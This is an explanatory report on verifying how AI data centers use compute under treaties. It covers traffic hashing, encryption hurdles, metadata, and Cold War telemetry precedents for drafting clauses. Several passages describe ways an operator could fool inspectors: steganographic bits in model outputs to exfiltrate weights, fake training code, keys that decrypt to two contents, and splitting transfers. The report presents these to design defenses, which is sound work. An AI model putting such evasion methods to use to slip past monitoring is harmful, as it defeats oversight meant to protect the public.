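Byte counts can't show whether a pod served only approved models or trained one by itself. To answer such questions, an inspector can ask the operator to declare what its machines did, then check some of those declarations against what taps recorded at the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya expects rival states to need such checks because totals, such as the share of computing power used for training, show little about which models ran or what people used them for. Cankaya also writes on Substack as nacicankaya, so much of the published work on this method comes from one researcher and a few collaborators.

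### Recording hashes now and checking data later

SHA-256 is a common function for making hashes, which are short digests of data. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, while the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. In practice, nobody can find a second piece of data with the same hash, so an operator can't swap in different data once an inspector holds the hash.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied this idea to training records. The operator would initially give the inspector only hashes of its records. Later, it would supply the records themselves inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Cankaya applies it to network traffic:

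1. A tap hashes packets in groups, without interpreting them, and both sides receive the hashes.
2. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. It keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains.
3. At any later time, the inspector picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a secure facility inside its own data center. The operator, the inspector and a third party each have a small cluster there that they trust. The clusters separately compare the data with the hashes, rerun the declared computation and apply the agreement's rules.
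5. The facility releases a verdict only if all three clusters agree.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

A small sample is enough to catch frequent cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the probability is 9.5 percent for 100 checks and 95 percent for 3,000, however many records there are in total.

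The operator could also supply genuine data with a misleading explanation. Baker and colleagues describe training code that appears to adjust a model's weights but actually copies in finished weights hidden in the training data, so rerunning the code would give the expected result. They suggest requiring a random order for the training data and checking that the model remembers the examples it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defenses.

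### What encryption changes

After encryption, the bytes a tap hashes no longer directly match the data the operator keeps. In this toy cipher, the sender encrypts the message 4 7 2 twice. Each time, it combines a secret key with a nonce, a value used only once, to produce secret digits. It then adds these to the message digit by digit and drops any tens.

| Nonce | Secret digits | What crosses the link |
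|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 1 9 | 9 8 1 |
| 19 | 3 6 6 | 7 3 8 |

To pass a useful check, an operator needs the key, the nonce, and either the message or the encrypted data. Suppose the tap hashes the encrypted data 9 8 1, and the inspector asks about that hash six months later. An operator that kept only the message can't reproduce the hash. One that kept the message and key but lost the nonce might try 19 and get 7 3 8, whose hash doesn't match. An operator that kept 9 8 1 could match the hash, but without the key this would prove only that it had stored unreadable digits.

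If the tap hashed whole packets, including their headers, the operator would have to reproduce every header exactly, and nacicankaya notes that companies don't usually keep headers for long. The tap could instead hash only the contents. Alternatively, somebody could store the headers too, but that would roughly triple the inspector's storage. IPsec and PSP put the changing part of the nonce in a readable header field, so anyone who saved the headers would also have it.

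A hash of encrypted data also doesn't commit the operator to one set of contents, because AES-GCM, the cipher that most of these schemes use, doesn't tie encrypted data to a single key. Cryptographers have built files that decrypt without error under two different keys and show different contents under each. An operator that prepared such data in advance could later disclose the key that reveals the harmless version. Recording a hash of each session key when the session begins would prevent this, because the operator could then disclose only that key.

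### The ICML 2026 design

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the most detailed version of the method. It specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that all traffic between a data center and the outside world would pass through. The device would hash the contents, overwrite header fields that could carry hidden messages, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing couldn't carry messages either. Some header fields need unpredictable values for security, so both sides would generate those values together, with neither able to control the result.

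The team also worked out what the operator would have to store. In their example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If two replies are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator therefore needs an index that shows which parts of which replies each hash covers. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, a year of replies, packaged as a chatbot sends them, would fill 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

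Hashing small pieces of unencrypted text would let the inspector work out the contents by guessing. A model has perhaps 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered one token and the rest of the message were predictable, the inspector could hash every possibility in advance and look up each hash it received. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. Hashes of encrypted traffic don't have this weakness, because an inspector without the key can't calculate the encrypted form of a guess.

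The main proposed way to handle encryption is to place the device where traffic is unencrypted. A gateway would decrypt incoming traffic, and the device would hash the decrypted data. If the internal links were encrypted too, the device would hash the encrypted data, and the operator would store the session keys for the secure facility to use after the sessions ended. An operator could hide messages in its choice of keys, so the proposed remedy is to generate the keys jointly as well.

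This covers ordinary encryption, where the operator can obtain its own keys, but the paper doesn't discuss keys that confidential-computing hardware hides from the operator. Overwriting headers may also conflict with some encryption schemes. TLS leaves port numbers and TCP sequence numbers readable, so the device can replace them. IPsec encrypts those fields and authenticates its own packet counter, so the receiver would reject a packet if the device changed its counter.

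It is also unclear how often traffic reaches the data center encrypted. Cankaya and colleagues write that modern companies encrypt all internal transit, while nacicankaya writes that companies usually remove TLS at the edge of their own network, so traffic often arrives unencrypted. Google says it uses PSP encryption between its data centers, which fits the first account. An inspector would have to check each operator's practice before choosing where to put the device.

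The design has been tested only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mb/s. It also leaves a gap unrelated to encryption. Reruns of a model don't always match the original exactly, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of its replies. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that comes to 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact reruns would close the gap, and Cankaya argues that they are possible if the operator logs its hardware, weights, software versions, division of work and the number of requests handled together at each step.

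### Links inside the data center

The ICML design covers only the outside link, so it aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving but doesn't prevent the work itself. Hashing the traffic between servers could help, but the operator could not store all the original traffic. In nacicankaya's example, the scale-out links of one 256-GPU unit can carry 204.8 Tb/s, or 2.2 million TB a day at full speed. That is more than the 100,000 GPUs in the ICML example would send outside in a year.

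nacicankaya therefore proposes sampling these links. The tap could store the sampled tensors (blocks of numbers such as gradients or activations), or the operator could try to recreate them. Recreating them is the more speculative option, because a single wrong bit changes the hash. On an encrypted link, the operator would also have to reproduce the way its software had cut the data into packets, which normally varies from run to run.

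Encryption could make it easier to let the tap store samples, because the tap would hold only unreadable data and the operator would need to keep only the keys. An operator might still object, since anyone who later obtained the keys could read the samples. Cankaya wants confidential data to stay in the operator's building even when encrypted, so the tap's storage would have to stay there too.

### Four ways to make the data readable

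The simplest solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted. The inspector then needs no keys, but customers lose hardware protection against a dishonest data-center operator. nacicankaya argues that taps could replace much of that protection, because anyone stealing customers' data would have to send it over a monitored link. This is only partly convincing, because the taps would record the stolen data as hashes, and somebody would still have to pick out the right hashes and ask about them. Software can also encrypt data before it reaches an unencrypted link, so the inspector would have to confirm that the samples were readable.

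Alternatively, the operator can encrypt its links and retain the keys. *Build Implementation*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes working laboratory systems that do this for TLS 1.3. In one, a central key manager gives each server a key pair to use for a fixed period. Anyone with that key pair and a recording of a session's opening messages can calculate the session key. In another, a program on the server copies every session key into a store and files it under an identifier that TLS sends unencrypted. The key for a recorded session can then be looked up by that identifier, but the store grows with the number of sessions.

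NIST built these systems for an organization that trusts its own servers, whereas a treaty inspector would not trust the operator's. The inspector can test a key by using it, because a wrong key normally fails the cipher's integrity check. A missing key is a bigger problem, since the operator could claim to have lost exactly the keys that would expose a violation. Storing the keys should be easy, as ten million 32-byte keys take up only 320 MB. But a thief who copied the stored keys and had recorded the traffic could decrypt all of it.

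A third method is to decrypt the traffic at a device that both parties accept. NIST tested this too, with a middlebox that ends one encrypted session, reads the data and sends it on through a second session. The middlebox held the private keys of all the servers behind it, so anyone who took control of it could read or change all their traffic. On an unencrypted link, the operator could put optical splitters on both sides of such a device and confirm that it didn't alter the contents. When the device re-encrypts the data, what enters and what leaves look unrelated, and the operator needs the keys to both sessions to compare them. The delay added by the device would matter little to chatbot users but could slow down exchanges between accelerators.

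The last method runs the check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a chip that confidential-computing mode depends on. Software there could examine the data before encryption and send the inspector only a signed verdict. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to do so, because a commercial supplier might be unable to resist pressure from a foreign government or its own. A company and a domestic regulator that already rely on the same chips might be willing to trust the maker.

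| Method | Whom one must trust | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave tapped links unencrypted | Customers must trust the operator and its staff | Software that encrypts data before it reaches the link |
| Retain keys for later disclosure | The operator must trust whoever guards the keys | Lost or stolen keys; hardware that won't release them |
| Decrypt at an agreed device | Both sides must trust the device with readable traffic | A compromised device; chips that refuse to connect to it |
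| Check inside a TEE | Both sides must trust the chip's maker | A flaw in the chip; a maker that secretly helps one side |

### Why confidential-computing mode is the hard case

In confidential-computing mode, the operator may never hold the encryption keys. nacicankaya points out that if the keys are also temporary, not even the manufacturer can recover them after the session. Even if an inspector had a perfect recording of the traffic, an innocent operator could not then decrypt it to show what it contained.

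nacicankaya mentions an active tap in the middle of the connection as a possible workaround. But a device in the middle would have to get past the user's check of the GPU's signed report or be listed as an approved participant, so it would probably need the chip maker's help.

The problem may be smaller when an operator trains its own models. Gu and colleagues observed that CUDA on the H100 retrieves keys inside the virtual machine, so whoever controls the virtual machine might be able to save them with modified software. An AI company running its own job controls the virtual machine as well as the host, but a cloud company controls only the host and would need its customer to save the keys. The H100 finding concerns PCIe traffic, though, and software in the virtual machine might never have access to the keys that GPUs use for NVLink.

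Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions zero-knowledge proofs as another possibility for encrypted traffic but doesn't develop the idea. Such a proof would let an operator show that a recorded message decrypts to permitted data without revealing the data or the key. The operator would still need to know the key, so the proof wouldn't help with keys locked inside a chip. Proofs about AI computations also take a lot of compute. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take one GPU four weeks.

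It is uncertain how often inspectors would face the harder case of an encrypted internal network. nacicankaya's April 2026 estimate that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks is based on which chips encrypt their links and cites no survey of operators. NVIDIA's Rubin generation may already have changed that share, but production figures don't show how many buyers turn encryption on. Negotiators in late 2026 should treat the estimate as unconfirmed and ask each operator what it encrypts.

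### What metadata adds

Hashes let an inspector check what the operator discloses, and metadata can show whether the operator left something out. Suppose a pod's manifest lists replies with 100 million tokens in one day. At 250 bytes per token, they account for 25 GB. If the inspector's meter counted 60 GB leaving the pod, the operator still has to explain 35 GB. A heavily compressed training update for a trillion-parameter model would need only 27 GB. Packet counters can also reveal omissions. If the operator produces packets 1,000 to 1,400 and 1,600 to 2,000 of an encrypted session, the inspector can tell that packets 1,401 to 1,599 are missing without decrypting anything.

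Metadata also helps the inspector decide which hashes to ask about. Random checks can find frequent violations but are likely to miss rare, serious ones. In the ICML example, a stolen 1 TB model would make up less than a millionth of a year's outgoing traffic. If the inspector sampled in proportion to volume, 3,000 checks would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of sampling any of it. The inspector would have a much better chance by starting with unusually large transfers, unfamiliar addresses or busy periods that the manifest didn't explain. Some checks should stay random, because the operator could respond by splitting the model into small transfers to familiar addresses.

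Inside the data center, the operator could help the inspector by labeling each transfer. nacicankaya suggests adding the job number, tensor type, layer and training step, which would take up very little space. Without labels, the secure facility would have to search an entire rerun to find where a sampled tensor belonged. On an encrypted link, the labels would have to go in the manifest or in a part of the packet that stays readable, such as the bytes before PSP's crypt offset. The operator could write false labels, but it wouldn't know in advance which transfers the inspector would check.

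## What could an agreement require operators to leave readable?

How much an inspector can learn from a data center's traffic depends on choices the operator could change overnight, such as its encryption mode or whether it pads a link. An agreement could fix those choices in advance. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with missile tests, and their three attempts to solve it are the closest precedent.

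### SALT II and the word "impedes"

During a test flight, a long-range missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. Each superpower listened to the other's telemetry. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a test usually involved 40 to 60 channels of data, and the Soviet Union had encrypted some of them since the mid-1970s.

SALT II (1979), a treaty to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, let both countries encrypt missile-test telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". It did not list the data that verification required. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that this left the country conducting the test to decide what was required. Some American officials had noticed the gap while the treaty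 was still a draft, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report from the time.

The gap mattered most for a missile the United States called the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry) differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 percent. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance on another missile, so it described the SS-25 as a modernized SS-13. The United States calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. The Soviet chief of staff replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's.

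Readable telemetry might have settled the argument over the SS-25, but American officials told the Washington Post that the Soviet Union encrypted that missile's telemetry most extensively. The Soviet Union insisted that it encrypted no more than the treaty permitted. The Americans called the encryption a serious violation, but conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

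The United States also could not explain its complaint in full. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes a secret American report on the talks. When American diplomats objected to the encryption, a Soviet official asked which information they could not pick up. The diplomats refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of American listening equipment.

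The failure probably had other causes besides vague wording. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, and the same Soviet official argued that the treaty did not strictly bind either side. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, believed that the Soviet Union increased its encryption once it knew the Senate would not ratify the treaty.

### START I's list

Article X of the *START I Treaty*, which the two countries signed in 1991, replaced the judgment call with specific rules. A country testing a missile had to broadcast all the measurements the missile made. It could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or "encapsulate" the data, which meant storing it on board for later recovery.

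The Soviet Union could have evaded a ban on encryption alone by recording telemetry on tape instead of broadcasting it. During the SALT II period, Robinson's *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported that the Soviet Union was developing tapes that a missile could drop by parachute. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) recommended that the Soviet Union also keep its transmitting power and signal settings unchanged so that American satellites could still receive the broadcasts.

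After each test, the testing country also handed over recordings and a guide to interpreting them. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required it to describe the format of nearly all the data. But it had to identify only the measurements that showed how the missile accelerated, when its stages separated and when it released its warheads, so the other side could read the remaining values without being told what they measured.

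As an exception, the treaty let each country encrypt or encapsulate data on up to 11 flight tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. It could encrypt data only from tests of retired and former types of missile, plus two tests a year of one existing type. Even then, it could not encrypt data about the missile's stages.

### New START's single launch

New START, in force from 2011, required much less. A country could hide the telemetry from any launch it did not intend to share. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, renewed every year from 2012 to 2019, set the exchange at telemetry from one launch per country per year. The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would share data from its aging missiles and not from the new ones the United States most wanted to understand.

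The Congressional Research Service explains the looser rules partly by the treaty's different limits, which required different information. Relations had also improved by 2010, but the improvement did not last. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped sharing telemetry when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States stopped in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026).

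### What carries over to a data center

START I's drafting is the best model for a clause on data-center traffic. It specified which data had to stay readable and banned other ways of hiding that data. The receiving country could also check some of the data it was given. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* notes that partial broadcasts from a warhead helped the other side confirm that tapes of the warhead's encapsulated data were authentic. Inspectors could similarly use a tap to help confirm that an operator's logs are authentic.

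Data-center traffic differs from missile tests in scale and ownership. Missile tests are occasional events that a government announces and controls. A data center's links carry millions of packets a second, all day, and many of them may belong to customers who never agreed to an inspection. Exempting a limited number of events, as START I did, would make sense for loading a model but not for ordinary traffic.

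A missile test is also easier to check from outside than a computation. Radar and satellites can track the flight, so false telemetry could contradict the tracking data. An inspector has fewer independent measurements of a computation, and the operator's software writes most of the headers.

An AI agreement could require less disclosure than START I, which made the contents of missile telemetry readable. An operator could leave its packet headers readable and still encrypt every prompt and gradient.

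### The terms of a clause

The clause would need to list approved encryption modes, not just name a standard, because a standard such as IPsec can either leave the servers' addresses readable or hide them. The clause would also have to specify where each tap goes, because optical-layer encryption defeats only taps on the fiber.

Operators have to replace weak encryption quickly, so the list must be easy to update. START I required a country to demonstrate new recording equipment at least 30 days before the first test that used it. An operator could similarly demonstrate a new encryption mode on a spare link, so the inspector could confirm that the agreed fields were still readable. An urgent security fix could not wait 30 days, so the operator would need permission to install it first and demonstrate it afterwards.

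The clause should also list the readable header fields byte by byte, because "leave headers readable" would be open to the same disputes as "impedes." With PSP, for example, the two sides could agree on a crypt offset. An offset of 9 would show the inspector the length of each write, but it would also expose eight gradient values in most packets, or about 1.6 billion values per training step for Llama 3.1 405B. An operator would therefore have good reason to insist on an offset of 5, which exposes no gradient values.

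Addresses are useful only if the inspector knows which machines they belong to. The operator would declare a map of addresses to servers and pods and report every change, because software can reassign an address in seconds. The inspector could check the map against the traffic at its taps. If the map gives an address to server A, packets from that address should not enter the network through server B's cable. This check would not catch relaying, in which A sends data to B and B forwards it to C, because the flow records would show two ordinary exchanges.

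Whether the clause needs to limit padding depends on what the inspector measures. If the agreement caps total bytes, padding counts against the operator's allowance and needs no rule. If the inspector relies on flow records, padding can disguise the size and timing of an exchange, so the clause would have to ban the padding options in IPsec and MACsec or confine them to declared links, and do the same for tunnels. Software can still get around these limits by adding useless data or building another tunnel before the traffic reaches the layer that the inspector can observe.

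The reporting interval determines which patterns the inspector can see. If a pod sent 500 GB every 83 minutes, as in the low-communication example, most hourly totals would be about 500 GB and the others close to zero. A daily total would be about 8.6 TB and would not show the 83-minute cycle. To detect the 6.2-second steps of conventional training, the meter would have to report at least every three seconds.

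If the inspector may later check contents, the operator also has to keep its session keys. The agreement would specify how long the keys are kept, who guards them, and whether monitored links may use hardware that never releases its keys. The retention period has to be longer than the time allowed for complaints, or an operator could delete the keys while a complaint was still possible.

Maintenance and model loading need exceptions, for which START I's quotas are a useful precedent. The clause could allow a fixed number of exceptions a month, each with advance notice, a time limit and a declared purpose, and could restrict those for model loading to incoming traffic. Most importantly, an exception should lift the bandwidth limit but keep the metering on, so that the operator still has to account for everything that crosses the link.

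Disputes would need a much faster procedure than START I's. Under an amended deadline, a country had 65 days after a missile test to hand over its tapes. The receiving country then had 45 days to complain, and the first had 30 days to reply. The joint commission might not hear of a problem until 140 days after the test. Missiles take years to develop and deploy, but a large training run could be over by then. A data-center clause might give the operator a day to explain an unexpected total and the inspector a right to visit within a week. If the operator neither explained the total nor allowed the visit, the link could drop to its slowest setting until the two sides resolved the matter.

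An agreed tap would avoid part of the trouble the United States had under SALT II. Both sides would know exactly what the tap records, so the inspector could point to a missing field without revealing a secret listening system. The inspector might still want to hide how it analyzes the records, since an operator that knew the method could design traffic to defeat it.

### One clause at three levels

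No AI agreement in force, and no official draft published by early December 2026, appears to contain a clause of this kind. The following wording is an invented illustration:

> On each link listed in Annex A, the operator shall allow the inspector's meter to record the data specified in Annex B. The operator shall use only the encryption modes, padding and tunnels listed in Annex C. The meter shall remain on during maintenance and model loading.

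Annex B would be the hard part to negotiate. The table applies three versions of the annex to Scher and Thiergart's training example, in which a pod of 128 GPUs sends 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. The table's figures cover only outgoing traffic and assume that each GPU's share of the exchange produces three flow records per step.

| Annex B | Outgoing data recorded in an hour | What the inspector gains | What the operator reveals |
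|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly byte counts | One number, about 470 TB | An upper limit on what the pod sent | How busy the pod is |
| Flow records | About 223,000 records | Which machines work together, and the rhythm of the steps | Model size, division of work, training speed, breakdowns |
| Full headers | About 115 billion headers, or 6 TB | Exact message lengths, separate connections, gaps in packet numbers | Detailed timing of the software, and clues about customers' conversations if the link carries them |

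An inspector can't work out a model's size from byte counts alone. A total of 470 TB could come from a model with 405 billion parameters or from one a tenth that size that takes ten steps for each step of the larger model. With flow records, the inspector could tell the two apart by adding up the traffic in one burst. If it came to 810 GB, dividing by two bytes per value would give 405 billion parameters, though the inspector would have to correct for extra traffic if the pods averaged their gradients in a ring. Many companies keep the size of their models secret, and for that reason alone an operator might accept hourly counts but refuse flow records.

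Even hourly counts reveal something about the business, though. An hour's traffic on the outside link of the 256-GPU chatbot service that nacicankaya describes would be about 346 GB, or 1.4 billion tokens. A competitor with those totals could track the service's growth and see which hours people used it. Flow records from the same link would be far more sensitive, because they would list customers' addresses and connection times. The meter could replace every outside address with the word "customer," but this would make it harder to notice a large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

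Full headers give the inspector the least benefit relative to the burden they place on the operator. Flow records already contain what LLMPrism needed to reconstruct training jobs. Headers would mainly help the inspector find missing packets and measure individual messages, which matters when checking a specific declaration. A reasonable compromise would be continuous byte counts on every link, flow records on links between pods, and full headers only for short periods during a dispute. Operators that can't reveal the size of their models would still object to the flow records.

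### The security objection

Operators can fairly object that a clause written for inspectors would also help thieves. The address map shows an intruder where each pod is, and flow records show which servers receive a model's weights and when. A saboteur could use the same records to find the links a training run depends on. Retained keys are worse because they also decrypt past traffic. A list of approved encryption modes might also delay the adoption of better protection, including newer options that hide packet sizes.

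The inspector may work for a rival state. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the information needed to verify a treaty from the broader information that intelligence agencies want, but one stream of data can supply both. Gertz notes that intercepted telemetry also helped the United States judge how dangerous a missile was and plan defenses against it. A rival could similarly learn from flow records how a leading company trains its models.

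Confidentiality rules offer some protection. Under START I, a country could not publish the telemetry it received unless the other side agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*. A similar rule would keep an operator's records from its commercial competitors, but a rival state that received the records could still study them.

Aggregation is a stronger answer, because a thief can't steal detail that nobody recorded. The meter could add up the traffic of many users, or of several pods, before reporting it. Totals for several pods would hide each pod's workload, but they would also hide a pod that exceeded its limit. To catch such a pod, the meter could check each pod's limit internally and report only the combined total and any breach.

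Delayed release helps protect information that loses its value quickly. Two-month-old traffic totals reveal little about a company's current demand, though its training methods may still be worth copying. A forbidden run might finish within two months, so the inspector can't wait that long for everything. It could receive any breach alarms and a hash of the records immediately, and the full records later. The hash would let the inspector detect any changes the operator made to the records in the meantime.

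Joint custody is best suited to keys. Suppose one digit of a key is 7. The operator keeps a random digit, say 9, and gives the inspector 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and dropping the ten leaves 7. The operator then deletes the original. Nobody can learn anything about the original from just one of the two digits, so a thief would have to break into both sides' stores.

This arrangement is weak because either side can block access. An operator that had broken the rules could refuse to hand over its half or claim to have lost it. The clause could treat a missing half as a violation, but then an honest operator would face penalties for a failed disk. A third party could also hold a share, with any two of the three enough to rebuild the key. The operator would then lose its veto and have to trust the inspector and the third party not to combine their shares in secret.
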